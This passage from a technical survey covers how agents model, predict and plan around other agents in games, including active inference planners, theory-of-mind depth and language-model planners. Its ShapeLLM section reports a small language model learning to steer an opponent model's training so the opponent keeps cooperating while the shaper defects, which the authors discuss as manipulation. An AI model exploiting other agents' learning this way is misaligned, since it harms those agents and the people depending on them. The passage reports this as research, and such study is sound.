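Garcia Segura and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in a method called ShapeLLM. Shaper depends on a recurrent network's memory, which the transformers behind most language models don't have, so ShapeLLM puts the memory into the prompt. The prompt gives the shaping model the rules of the game, the last pair of moves and a count of how often each outcome has occurred in the trial so far. The model answers with a single token, such as "C" for cooperate. The counts keep the prompt short but omit the order of events.

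Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from 2024. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. The opponent saw only the rules and the last pair of moves, and learned by reinforcement after each episode. The shaper learned only at the end of each trial. All training ran on one A100 GPU. The table gives average rewards per round in 100 games after training.

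| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 4 for defecting alone and 1 when both defect, so the shaper came close to the highest possible reward. Its opponent kept cooperating, even though the shaper almost always defected and defecting too would have earned the opponent ten times as much. The shaper cut its cooperation sharply early in training, held it steady for a while, and then stopped cooperating almost entirely. The opponent probably kept cooperating because an agent that almost always cooperates has little experience of defecting, and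 so little chance to learn that it would pay better.

Shaping can also help both players. In the Stag Hunt, players do best when both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. Nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners learned to hunt hares, while every pair with a shaper learned to hunt the stag. In the last game, the shaper earned 6 for mutual cooperation instead of 3, and it taught an opponent with ordinary payoffs to cooperate.

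To test whether the shaper won only because it had more information, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner the counts for the current episode. This made no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma or Matching Pennies. In Chicken, the better-informed player seemed to gain, earning 2.60 against 1.38, but this depended on which letters stood for the opponent's moves, because the model was biased towards some letters before training began. With different letters, the better-informed player earned 1.00 and its opponent 3.00. The shaper won with both sets of letters.

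These experiments show that one language model can steer another's training through its moves alone, but not how easily this would happen outside the laboratory. The researchers adjusted the shaper's learning rate and other settings for individual games, and sometimes for individual opponents. Someone trying to manipulate an unfamiliar system might not be able to do this. The model was also very small by current standards, and it had no chance to reason before moving or to talk to its opponent. Larger models might be better both at shaping and at noticing that they're being exploited.

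### Predicting the whole game

Two papers from a Google-led team instead have an agent predict everything that will happen next, including its own moves. The first, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), is theoretical. Because an agent is part of the world that others are trying to predict, the paper's agent holds beliefs about whole "universes", each containing the agent and everything around it.

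If *i* predicts its own actions and is similar to *j*, perhaps because they're copies of one model, it can treat its own choice as evidence about *j*'s. Suppose that *i* plays a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and thinks that *j* will make the same choice as *i* with probability $m$. Then cooperating is worth $3m$ and defecting is worth $m + 5(1 - m)$, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff when $m$ exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. Someone who counts only the effects that a choice *causes* would defect whatever $m$ is, because *i*'s move doesn't change *j*'s. Meulemans and colleagues favor treating the choice as evidence, which philosophers call evidential decision theory. Demekas and colleagues' identical players cooperated for a similar reason, since they always saw their own moves matched.

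For such an agent's predictions to become accurate, the true universe has to be among the ones it considers. An interactive POMDP doesn't meet this condition when it faces an agent that reasons at its own level. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their agent does meet it, so two such agents can predict each other consistently without stopping at a chosen depth of reasoning. But this version considers every universe that a computer program could generate, and no real computer could run it. The proof shows what is possible in principle, but doesn't provide a method that needs little computation.

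The second paper offers a practical approximation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, train a small recurrent network to predict the next observation, reward and action from everything that has happened in the game so far. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each observation contains both players' last moves, so predicting it means predicting the partner. To choose an action, the agent imagines the next 15 rounds inside the network and estimates the value of each option. It then adjusts its own predicted behaviour:

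$$\pi_i(a_i \mid h) \propto p(a_i \mid h)\, e^{\beta \hat{Q}_i(h, a_i)}$$

Here $h$ is the history of the game, $p$ is the network's prediction of what the agent itself will do, and $\hat{Q}_i$ is the value from the imagined rounds. With $\beta = 0.01$, an option worth 10 points more than the other gains only about 10% in odds. The agent plays many games with this slightly better policy, and the network then learns to predict the improved behaviour. Repeating this gradually improves the policy.

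The network first learned from 200,000 games between randomly generated strategies. Each of the 30 training phases then added 20,000 games, for a total of 800,000 games of 100 rounds each. An agent played half of its games against another learner and half against a partner with a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy had five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had.

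Cooperation between learners appeared only under these conditions. When agents trained only with other learners, they ended up defecting. They also defected if they were told at the start of each game who their partner was. Weis and colleagues explain this with a chain of three steps, and tested each one separately:

1. Varied partners force an agent to work out during the game whom it is facing and adapt to them.
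2. An agent that adapts is open to extortion, in which its partner makes cooperating the best available response but keeps most of the benefit. A new agent that trained against a frozen copy of an adapting agent learned to do this.
3. When two extortionate agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthens the change.

The third step was less reliable in agents that learned by a standard method without predicting the game. Some of these pairs cooperated at first and later returned to defection. But these agents also learned to cooperate when they trained with the full mixture of partners from the beginning, so explicit prediction of the partner isn't necessary for the result. Both kinds of agent had to infer from a partner's moves how to respond to it.

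The predictive agent simulates its partner in the sense that it runs an imagined future in which the partner responds to its moves. Because the prediction uses the whole history, the imagined partner can adapt as a real one would. But the agent's network, like Shaper's, has no separate component for the partner's preferences, transition model or learning rule, so by the distinctions used so far it is a very capable imitator. The network may have formed something like preferences internally, but accurate predictions of familiar kinds of partner don't show whether it has.

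The table compares the methods. In every case, *i* also needs its own reward and a record of the moves.

| Method | What else *i* needs | Cost per decision | Cost of training | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOQA | *j*'s rewards and an estimate of its action values | One pass through a network | First derivatives from sampled games; about 2 hours on an A100 for the 3×3 Coin Game | *j* ignores its action values, or is slow to learn them |
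| Best Response Shaping | *j*'s rewards and a varied collection of policies | One pass through a network | A second network, with simulated games to supply its inputs | The detective misses the real best response |
| Model-based opponent modelling | *j*'s rewards and an environment model | One pass, plus repeated imagination during play; linear in levels, exponential in moves ahead | Practice games against many opponents | Errors build up from level to level; several opponents make it expensive |
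| M-FOS and Shaper | Many partners that learn as *j* does | One pass through a network | Whole learning histories; 100,000 rounds per trial in Souly and colleagues' tests | *j* learns in an unfamiliar way, or the group is large |
| ShapeLLM | A partner that learns between episodes | One token from a language model | 500 rounds per trial, with settings tuned to the game | No evidence yet beyond a small model and two-move games |
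| Sequence-model prediction | A varied mixture of partners | 15 imagined rounds for each option | 800,000 games | Cooperation fails without varied partners; no preferences to edit when payoffs change |

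## Planning with a partial model instead of enumerating every counterfactual

Once agent *i* can predict *j*, it still has to choose its own actions several steps ahead. The most thorough method is exhaustive counterfactual planning, in which *i* evaluates every combination of both agents' actions and possible observations, up to its planning horizon. A partial simulation lets *i* skip most of these combinations, because it indicates which of *j*'s actions are likely.

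### The size of the joint tree

At each step, *i* has $|A_i|$ possible actions and *j* has $|A_j|$. Afterwards *i* makes one of $|O_i|$ possible observations and *j* makes one of $|O_j|$. The tree has to include *j*'s observations because they affect what *j* believes, and so what it does next. With a planning horizon of $H$ steps, the number of paths is

$$\left(|A_i| \cdot |A_j| \cdot |O_i| \cdot |O_j|\right)^H$$

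Suppose two robots share a small grid. Each can stay or move in any of eight directions, moves are deterministic, and both robots see everything. Each pair of moves then leads to one observation per robot, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 combinations per step and 81³ = 531,441 paths over three steps. Uncertain observations make the number of paths much larger. In the two-agent tiger game, each agent has three actions and six possible observations, which gives 324 combinations per step and about 34 million paths over three steps.

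If *i* keeps only one predicted action for *j* at each step, the robots' tree shrinks to 9³ = 729 paths. *i* must also make 1 + 9 + 81 = 91 predictions, one for each possible sequence of its own earlier moves, because *j*'s second move may depend on *i*'s first. If *i* has already solved *j*'s decision problem for every state, it can look up each prediction.

A third robot would raise the joint tree to 729³ paths, or about 387 million. The tree with one predicted action for each of the other robots would still have 729. (Nesting depth adds a separate cost.)

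### What a single prediction leaves out

Keeping only *j*'s most likely action works well if *i* is nearly certain of it, or if *j*'s less likely actions wouldn't matter much. Otherwise *i* can miss a serious risk. Suppose *i* can reach its goal through a doorway, or by a detour that reduces its reward by 1. There is a 5% chance that *j* goes to the doorway too, and a collision would reduce *i*'s reward by 100. If *i* plans around *j*'s most likely action, which is to stay away, it takes the doorway. But the expected loss from a collision is 5, so the detour is better.

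Errors also accumulate with each step. If each prediction has a 90% chance of being right, the whole predicted sequence has a 73% chance of being right after three steps and only 21% after fifteen. *i* can reduce this problem by replanning after every move, as long as the first move doesn't turn out to be a mistake.

Keeping *j*'s two most likely actions at each step would give 18³ = 5,832 paths, still far fewer than the full tree. But in the doorway example, the dangerous action might be only the third most likely. *i* could instead average over *j*'s actions, weighting each by its probability, which is enough for choosing a single move. However, an average can't represent a plan over several steps such as "wait to see what *j* does, then respond", because that plan needs a separate branch for each thing *i* might see.

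### Sophisticated inference

Active inference has a tree search that includes such branches, which Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, developed for a single agent. An active inference agent chooses actions with low expected free energy. In plain words, an action scores well if it is likely to lead to outcomes that the agent prefers, and also if it is likely to tell the agent something about the state. One common form is

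$$G(o_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln P(o_{t+1}) - I(o_{t+1})\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[G(o_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\right]$$

$P(o_{t+1})$ expresses the agent's preference as a probability, so it is high for outcomes the agent wants. An outcome with $P = 0.5$ adds 0.69 to the score, and one with $P = 0.01$ adds 4.61. The term $I(o_{t+1})$ measures how much the observation would change the agent's beliefs. The last term is the average score of whatever the agent would do next, which the agent computes with the same formula.

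Friston and colleagues use a rat in a maze to illustrate the difference this last term makes. One arm of the maze contains a reward and another a shock, and the rat doesn't know which is which. A third arm contains a cue that is right 95% of the time. The rat has two moves and can't leave either of the first two arms once it enters. If the reward is worth 1 and the shock −1, every fixed sequence of moves, such as "cue, then left", is worth 0 on average. Following the cue is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. To find this plan, the rat has to work out what it would believe and do after each possible cue. In a game with two agents, *j*'s last move can serve as the cue.

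Planning for every possible observation with a full recursive search takes far more computation than scoring every fixed sequence of actions. *On efficient computation in active inference* (Paul, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with eight actions, 100 hidden states and a planning horizon of 15. Scoring the fixed sequences takes about 100 × 8¹⁵, or 3.5 × 10¹⁵, calculations, while the recursive search takes about (100 × 8)¹⁵, or 3.5 × 10⁴³.

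### Pruning the tree

Friston and colleagues therefore stop following a branch when the agent is unlikely to take the action, or unlikely to see the outcome, that leads to it. They give a probability of 1/16 as an example threshold.

Pruning helps more when the probabilities are concentrated on a few moves. If a robot considers its nine moves equally good, each has a probability of 1/9, which is above the threshold, so none is pruned. If one of *j*'s moves and three of *i*'s survive at every step, only 27 of the 531,441 paths remain, and much of that reduction comes from predicting *j* confidently.

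The threshold doesn't depend on how much is at stake. *j*'s 5% chance of going to the doorway is below 1/16, so *i* would discard that possibility and walk into the same danger as before. Paul and colleagues point out that pruning can also make the agent miss an outcome it wants deeper in the tree. They describe a grid where the goal is eight steps away. If the agent prefers only the goal, it has no reason to choose one first move over another until it plans all eight steps. If it also has milder preferences for the squares on the way, planning four steps ahead is enough, but someone has to supply those preferences or the agent has to learn them.

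*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) describes a related rule for abandoning a policy once its expected free energy is much higher than that of the best policy so far. According to the paper, this rule can't cope with deep trees and long horizons. It suggests a hierarchy in which a higher level plans slow changes and a lower level fills in the quick ones.

### Working backwards from the horizon

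Paul and colleagues use dynamic programming instead of a tree. The agent starts at the last step, scores each action in each situation, and uses those scores to evaluate the step before. Their example requires a table of 100 × 8 × 15 = 12,000 scores, and computing each one involves averaging over what might happen next.

The two robots can benefit in the same way, because different paths often lead to the same positions and there are only 81 ways to place two robots on a 3×3 grid (counting those where they share a square). The table below gives the number of cases *i* has to evaluate once it can predict *j* in every position.

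| How *i* plans | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with all of *j*'s actions | 531,441 | 3.5 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Tree with one predicted action for *j* | 729 | 59,049 | 3.5 billion |
| Backwards, with one predicted action for *j* | 2,187 | 3,645 | 7,290 |
| Backwards, averaging over all nine of *j*'s actions | 19,683 | 32,805 | 65,610 |

At three steps, the tree with one predicted action is the smallest. By ten steps, working backwards takes far less computation, even when *i* keeps every action that *j* might take, along with its probability. So when there are few states and *i* can see them, *i* can keep its uncertainty about *j* and still plan with a manageable amount of computation. The nested MDPs and I-POMDP Lite described earlier predict *j* by planning over states in this way.

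The method loses its advantage if situations rarely repeat. When *i* can't see the state, its best action depends on its whole belief, and different histories usually lead to different beliefs. Paul and colleagues keep the table small by giving it one entry for each pair of observation and action, so two histories that end in the same observation lead to the same choice even if they justify different beliefs. A similar problem arises when *j* learns. For example, the partner that tallied *i*'s responses behaves differently as its tallies change, so *i* would have to include the tallies in the state.

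### A tree with separate beliefs for each agent

Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, extended sophisticated inference to two agents. Their modelling agent *i* keeps four sets of beliefs: where *i* itself is, what the rest of the world is like, where *j* is, and what *j* believes about the rest of the world. It can therefore represent a *j* that is wrong about something, which I-POMDP Lite can't. For each step of the planning horizon, *i* does the following:

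1. It scores *j*'s possible actions by *j*'s expected free energy, using *j*'s preferences and what it thinks *j* believes. It also works out how each action would change *j*'s beliefs.
2. For each of those actions, it adjusts its own beliefs about the world and then scores its own possible actions. For example, if *j* is about to eat an apple, *i* should expect the apple to be gone.
3. For each pair of actions, it works out what it might observe and what it would then believe.
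4. It does the same for *j*. To predict what *j* will see, it combines *j*'s position with its own beliefs about the world.
5. It passes the scores back from the ends of the branches to the start, averaging over observations and over *j*'s actions, and chooses its own action.

Step 4 would let Grace foresee that Harold, who believes the food truck is in the north lot, will walk there and find it empty. To look another step ahead, *i* repeats the process from the end of each branch. It prunes unlikely actions and observations, as in the single-agent version.

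This is more than a partial simulation in the sense used so far, since it tracks *j*'s beliefs about the state, but it still omits any reasoning by *j* about how *i* thinks. In the first of the two test tasks, each agent models the other as moving at random among its available moves, much like a level-0 agent in a nested simulation.

That task takes place on a 3×3 grid where two agents start in opposite corners and want to swap places. Each has the nine actions of the robots above, and two agents that enter the same square get stuck there permanently. The shortest route for both is through the centre. Without a model of each other, both agents took that route and got stuck. When one agent had the new planner, it predicted that the other would go through the centre and went around, even though its preferences included nothing about avoiding collisions. Both agents reached their goals.

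The planning horizon was three steps, so the unpruned tree has the 531,441 paths calculated earlier. (An appendix describes the planning tree of the agent without a model of the other as two steps deep.) Many paths in the unpruned tree are easy to discard, because an agent in a corner has only four valid moves and strongly dislikes the rest. Pitliya and colleagues show the successful agent's planning tree, which contains four routes around the centre.

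In the second task, two agents look for apples in the top and bottom rows of the grid, and each can see an apple only if it is on the same square. Both know about one apple in the bottom right corner and are equally far from it. Without a model of each other, both went for that apple and only one got it. The agent with the new planner expected to lose the apple to the other agent, so it went left with a probability of 0.95 to explore another square, and found an apple there. Each agent has six actions, so if each could make only two different observations per step, the unpruned tree would have 144³ paths, or nearly 3 million.

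The demonstration is very small. Pitliya and colleagues illustrate each condition with an example run, give no averages over repeated runs, and call for a systematic evaluation. They don't report run times, so it isn't clear how much computation the pruning saves. The modelling agent knew the other agent's goal in advance and used a fixed model of that agent, which never had the new planner. If both agents had the new planner, each would predict that the other was going through the centre, and both would be wrong.

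### Predicting the other agent and valuing its payoff

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026, revised August 2026) studies a planner that separates what *i* expects *j* to do from how much *i* cares about the result for *j*. The paper uses the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0.

Expected free energy takes a simple form here. For each move, *i* calculates the average payoff it would get and the average payoff *j* would get, and combines them:

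$$U(a_i) = (1 - \lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[r_i] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[r_j]$$

Expected free energy is the negative of this. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, for an agent that cares only about its own payoff, to 1, for one that cares only about *j*'s. When *i* is also learning about *j*, a move gets a bonus for the information it is likely to bring.

*i* needs a prediction of *j*'s move to calculate these averages, and can get one in two ways. One is a simple rule based on payoffs. *i* takes the rate $c$ at which it has cooperated so far, calculates what each move would earn *j* if *i* continued at that rate, and applies a softmax to the results. The rule never gives cooperation a probability above one half, because *j*'s payoff in the current round is always $1 + c$ higher if it defects.

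The other source is a particle filter, in which each particle is a guess at four of *j*'s traits: a general bias towards cooperating ($\alpha$), a tendency to reciprocate ($\rho$), the precision of its choices ($\beta$) and the weight it puts on *i*'s payoff ($\lambda_j$). According to each particle, *j* cooperates with probability

$$\Pr(a_j = C) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta x}}, \qquad x = \alpha + \rho f + 5\lambda_j - c - 1$$

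where $f$ is 1 if *i* cooperated in the previous round and −1 if it defected. A selfish particle with $\alpha = 1.5$, $\rho = 2$ and $\beta = 2$ behaves much like tit-for-tat. If *i* has cooperated half the time overall, this particle predicts cooperation with probability 0.98 after *i* cooperates and 0.02 after *i* defects. Particles that predicted *j*'s moves well gain weight by Bayes' rule. The more the particles agree with each other, the more *i* relies on them instead of the payoff-based rule.

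The formula depends on $\alpha$ and $\lambda_j$ only through the sum $\alpha + 5\lambda_j$, so a *j* that cooperates out of habit ($\alpha = 3.5$, $\lambda_j = 0$) looks exactly like one that cares about *i* ($\alpha = 0$, $\lambda_j = 0.7$). This ambiguity is a familiar problem in inverse planning. When the real partner had a weight of $\lambda_j = 0.7$, the filter inferred a strong bias towards cooperating.

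Albarracin and colleagues give *i* a second active inference model, with the same structure as its own, to represent *j*, but this model only supplies a shared description of the game's states and outcomes. The two simpler predictors make the predictions, and the program doesn't run *j*'s full decision-making or simulate its policy inference.

To plan $H$ rounds ahead, *i* lists all $2^H$ sequences of its own moves and predicts *j*'s response at each step. A horizon of three gives 8 sequences, whereas listing every combination of both players' moves would give 64. A horizon of 20 would give about a million sequences, and Albarracin and colleagues expect to need sampling for long horizons. Each sequence is fixed in advance, like "cue, then left" in the rat's maze, so it can't make later moves depend on what *j* does. *i* partly makes up for this by planning again after every round.

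### Caring about the other agent's payoff

The main comparison used agents that look only one round ahead, over 100 rounds and 25 runs.

| Pairing | Rounds with mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
| Two selfish agents, without the particle filter | 0% |
| Two selfish agents, with the particle filter | 0% |
| Two agents with weight 0.6 and the particle filter | 95% |

Adding better prediction to a selfish agent didn't produce any cooperation. This follows from the payoffs. If *i* expects *j* to cooperate with probability $p$, some algebra on the combined payoff gives

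$$U(C) - U(D) = 5\lambda - 1 - p$$

A selfish agent that looks one round ahead prefers defection whatever it predicts, because the right-hand side is then always negative. The table gives *i*'s probability of cooperating at a precision of 4, the value Albarracin and colleagues used in several of their experiments.

| Weight on *j*'s payoff | If *i* expects *j* to defect | If *i* expects *j* to cooperate |
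|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.9997 | 0.98 |

Two agents with a weight of 0.6 that expect each other to cooperate should therefore both cooperate in about 96% of rounds, close to the measured 95%.

The table also shows a weakness of using a fixed weight. The agent is *more* willing to cooperate with a partner it expects to defect, because its cooperation then brings that partner 5 instead of 1. Selfish partners exploited agents with a weight of 0.6 almost completely, earning an average of 4.99 more per round. Against a partner that always defects, such an agent earned nothing while its partner earned 5 per round, even though the agent predicted the defections almost perfectly. Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting the weight depend on what *i* infers about *j*, but they haven't tested this.

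When both agents had the same weight and used the particle filter, mutual cooperation rose from 20% of rounds at a weight of 0.3 to 53% at 0.4 and 83% at 0.5. Learning about *j* mattered most near the middle of this range. When *i*'s weight was 0.4 and *j*'s was 0.7, the filter raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8%.

Some of the figures without the filter are hard to reconcile. With a weight of 0.2 for *i* and 0.7 for *j*, mutual cooperation occurs in 49% of rounds in one analysis and 1.8% in another, though the setting appears to be the same. The formula gives almost exactly these figures if *i* expects defection in the first analysis and cooperation in the second. The two analyses therefore seem to use different predictions of *j* under the same name. This doesn't affect the main comparison, but it makes the results without the filter a poor baseline for measuring what learning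 adds.

### Why a longer horizon amplifies the model

Albarracin and colleagues also gave *i* a longer planning horizon. Against tit-for-tat, *i* with a weight of 0.3 cooperated in 47.0% of rounds when it looked one round ahead and 94.7% when it looked two rounds ahead. Its average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93. Against a partner with the same weight that looked only one round ahead, mutual cooperation fell slightly as *i* looked further ahead, from 19.5% with a horizon of one round to 15.0% with two and 14.1% with three.

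The one-round figure against tit-for-tat arises because *i* tends to alternate between cooperating and defecting. It expects tit-for-tat to copy its last move, so it defects with probability 0.88 after cooperating and cooperates with probability 0.88 after defecting. Over a long game, it would cooperate about half the time.

When *i* plans over two rounds, it sees that its move now determines *j*'s next move. If *i* cooperates, *j* will cooperate next, and *i*'s best reply is then worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 by its own combined measure. If *i* defects, *j* will defect next, and *i*'s best reply is worth only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Cooperating now gains 2 in the second round and loses at most 0.5 in the first, so *i* should almost always cooperate. The measured rate is slightly lower, probably because *i* spends the early rounds learning what *j* does. *i* always plans to defect in the second round, but when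 that round arrives, it has a new second round ahead of it, so it cooperates again.

But if *i*'s move doesn't affect its prediction for the next round, the second round adds the same amount to both options, so it can't change the choice. Albarracin and colleagues measured how much more likely *i* thinks *j* is to cooperate after *i* cooperates than after it defects. The difference was about 0.99 for tit-for-tat and at most 0.08 for the other fixed strategies they tested, and only tit-for-tat caused a large change in *i*'s behaviour.

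When both players have a weight of 0.3, the formula above implies that *j* is slightly less willing to cooperate when it expects *i* to cooperate. Cooperating now therefore makes *j* a little less likely to cooperate later, and *i* takes this into account only if it plans beyond the current round. A longer horizon would also make *i* rely more on a mistaken model. If *i* wrongly believed that *j* reciprocates, planning further ahead would make *i* cooperate more, even though *j* never reciprocates.

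If *i* is selfish, with a weight of zero, cooperating now lowers its payoff in this round by at most 2. But against tit-for-tat, it raises *i*'s best payoff in the next round from 1 to 5. A selfish agent that predicted this and looked two rounds ahead should therefore cooperate. Albarracin and colleagues don't report a test of this case, although they accept that patient self-interest might produce some of the cooperation that concern for the partner produces in their model. Their earlier result about selfish agents shows that prediction alone isn't enough for an agent that looks one round ahead, but not that cooperation always requires concern for the partner.

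One part of the description is inconsistent. The algorithm listing uses the payoff-based rule for every round after the first, but in the account of the planning experiment, *i*'s simulated moves feed into the reciprocity trait. Only the second version can explain the tit-for-tat result, because under the payoff-based rule *j* becomes *less* likely to cooperate the more *i* cooperates.

### Sampling possible futures

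Monte Carlo methods evaluate a random sample of futures instead of listing them all. Agent *i* draws *j*'s actions from the probabilities it predicts, simulates each future, and averages the results. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, however many paths the full tree has. For example, if the total payoff has a standard deviation of 2, 100 samples give a standard error of 0.2 and 400 samples give 0.1. A small sample can still miss rare events. In the doorway example, ten samples would contain no collision about 60% of the time. Tree search improves on plain sampling by devoting more computation to promising moves. *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) uses it in active inference to avoid scoring every policy.

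Sampling requires a simulator that predicts both *j*'s actions and their results. DTPAgent, the system in *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning* (Jing, Li and colleagues, AAMAS 2026), uses one copy of a language model to predict the partner's next action and another to predict the next state and reward. Neither copy is trained for the task. Instead, the prompt contains examples of what has happened in the game so far, and the agent adds to its store of examples as it plays.

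DTPAgent simulates ten futures for each available action, running each to the end of the game and choosing its own later actions at random. It then takes the action with the best simulated result. Computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps left. With six available actions and 20 steps to go, one decision would take 6 × 10 × 20 = 1,200 simulated steps, or 2,400 calls to a language model. That is far less than simulating the full tree but still slow for a single move, and Jing and colleagues list the computation needed to run the models as a limitation.

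DTPAgent, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, played the cooperative cooking game Overcooked with partners that included programs imitating human players. Across five kitchen layouts, it generally scored higher than agents trained specifically for the game and other agents built on language models. Its score also tended to rise as the number of simulated futures per action increased from 1 to 20.

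DTPAgent predicted the human-like partner's next action correctly 50–62% of the time, depending on the kitchen, compared with 16–18% for random guessing and 14–24% for copying what the partner did in the most similar past situation. If errors were independent, three predictions in a row would all be right only 12–24% of the time. Still, replacing the language model's partner predictions with random ones lowered DTPAgent's scores considerably, so even moderately accurate predictions helped. This is probably because many mistakes about the partner don't change which action is best.

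DTPAgent judges each action by the best of its ten simulated futures rather than their average. This makes some sense when its own later moves are random, because an average would include many foolish moves it would never choose. But the best future may also be one where the partner happened to help or the language model made a favourable mistake. In the doorway example, one safe future out of ten would be enough for the method to ignore nine collisions. This is less of a problem in Overcooked because both players share the same reward. An opponent with different interests would have reason to avoid the moves this method relies on.

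Like other imitators, Jing and colleagues' partner model doesn't represent *j*'s preferences separately, so *i* can't enter new payoffs if a different dish becomes worth more. The language model might still predict that the partner will switch, based on what it has already learned about how people cook together.

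## How much simulation is worth its cost

A more detailed simulation of *j* takes agent *i* more computing time and helps *i* only if it improves *i*'s own choices. Agent *i* should therefore add a level of nesting, or a part such as a learning rule, only if it expects the improvement in its reward to outweigh the extra computation.

Suppose *i* could compute a more detailed prediction $\hat{\pi}$. It doesn't yet know what the result would be, but it has some idea of the possibilities. Its expected gain is

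$$V = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[\max_{a_i} U_i(a_i, \hat{\pi})\right] - \max_{a_i} \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[U_i(a_i, \hat{\pi})\right]$$

In the first term, *i* chooses after seeing the detailed prediction, and in the second, it chooses now, using its average expectation. The computation is worth doing if $V > c$, where $c$ is the cost of the computation in the same units as the reward. The formula assumes that the detailed prediction would be accurate, but deeper models don't always predict accurately.

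### A sharper prediction that changes nothing

In the earlier version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, *i* can sit out a round for a guaranteed 2. If *j* cooperates with probability $p$, defecting earns *i* an average of $1 + 4p$, so *i* should defect if $p$ is above 0.25 and sit out if it is below.

Suppose a partial simulation predicts that $p$ is 0.74, and a deeper one would return either 0.60 or 0.88 with equal probability. Agent *i* would defect in either case, earning 3.40 or 4.52. The average is 3.96, which is what the agent expects to earn without the deeper simulation. $V$ is therefore zero, so the deeper simulation isn't worth any additional compute.

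Now suppose the partial simulation predicts 0.30, and the deeper one would return 0.10 or 0.50 with equal probability. Without the deeper simulation, *i* defects and expects 2.2 points. With it, *i* would sit out and get 2 points if the result is 0.10, or defect and get 3 if it is 0.50, for an average of 2.5. The deeper simulation is therefore worth up to 0.3 points, or up to 3 points if *i* can reuse the result for ten such rounds.

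Agent *i* can also calculate the most any simulation could be worth. If it knew *j*'s actual move in the second case, it would earn 5 with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise, for an average of 2.9. That is 0.7 more than it expects now, so *i* can reject any simulation that costs more than 0.7 without estimating its benefit.

### What each extra level gains

*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) measures how much agents gain from each level of modeling their opponents, using simulated agents that play four zero-sum games against each other. A zero-order agent expects its opponent to repeat past moves, with more weight on recent ones. A first-order agent treats its opponent as zero-order and works out what it would do in that opponent's position. A second-order agent does the same for a first-order opponent, and so on.

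The first-order agent simulates part of its opponent, including how the opponent learns. It assumes that the opponent has preferences (the payoffs), expectations about the agent's next move, a planner and a way of updating those expectations, but no model of how the agent reasons. It also assumes that the opponent learns at the same speed as the agent.

Three of the games were versions of rock-paper-scissors. The elemental version has five moves, each beaten by one other. The version with lizard and Spock also has five moves, but each loses to two others, which makes an opponent harder to predict. In the fourth game, Limited Bidding, each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and uses one per round. The higher token wins. The table shows how agents did against opponents one order below them. An agent's learning speed ranges from 0, where it never updates, to 1, where it remembers only the last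 game.

| Game | First order against zero order | Second against first | Third against second | Fourth against third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | Wins on average at learning speeds above 0.1 | Wins by slightly less | Wins by a small margin, but can lose to a slow learner | No advantage; the faster learner wins |
| Elemental version | Wins | Wins | Wins by a small margin | No advantage; the faster learner wins |
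| With lizard and Spock | Usually wins, most clearly when learning speeds match | Loses if it learns slowly; wins on average at speeds above 0.7 | Beats slow learners, does poorly against fast ones | Very small advantage at similar speeds |
| Limited Bidding | Wins at learning speeds above 0.08 | Wins at speeds above 0.12, by a smaller margin | Barely wins | No advantage |

The first two levels clearly helped, and the third added little. De Weerd and colleagues initially suspected that three moves were too few for deep reasoning to matter, so they included the elemental version, but the third level added little there too. In *Agent-Based Models for Higher-Order Theory of Mind* (2014), de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij found the same pattern among trading agents, whose game isn't zero-sum. First- and second-order theory of mind improved their trades, and higher orders brought diminishing returns.

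None of these scores includes a penalty for computation. If they did, the third level would often fail the test. In all four zero-sum games, an agent can guarantee itself an average score of zero against an opponent of any depth by choosing at random, so deeper reasoning has to beat an alternative that takes almost no computation.

### Reasoning too deeply

A deeper agent can also do worse because it overestimates its opponent. Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors have just played rock, and each remembers only the last round and fully trusts its highest level of reasoning. A zero-order player expects rock again and plays paper. A first-order player expects paper and plays scissors, and a second-order player expects scissors and plays rock. A third-order player expects rock and plays paper, just as the zero-order player does.

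| *i*'s order | Against zero order (paper) | Against first order (scissors) | Against second order (rock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (paper) | tie | loss | win |
| First (scissors) | win | tie | loss |
| Second (rock) | loss | win | tie |
| Third (paper) | tie | loss | win |

An agent wins when it reasons one level above its opponent but loses when it reasons two levels above. Suppose *i* thinks that zero-order and first-order opponents are equally likely. Second-order reasoning would beat the first-order opponent and lose to the zero-order one, while first-order reasoning would beat the zero-order opponent and tie with the first-order one. The second level therefore has negative value for *i*, even before counting the extra computation.

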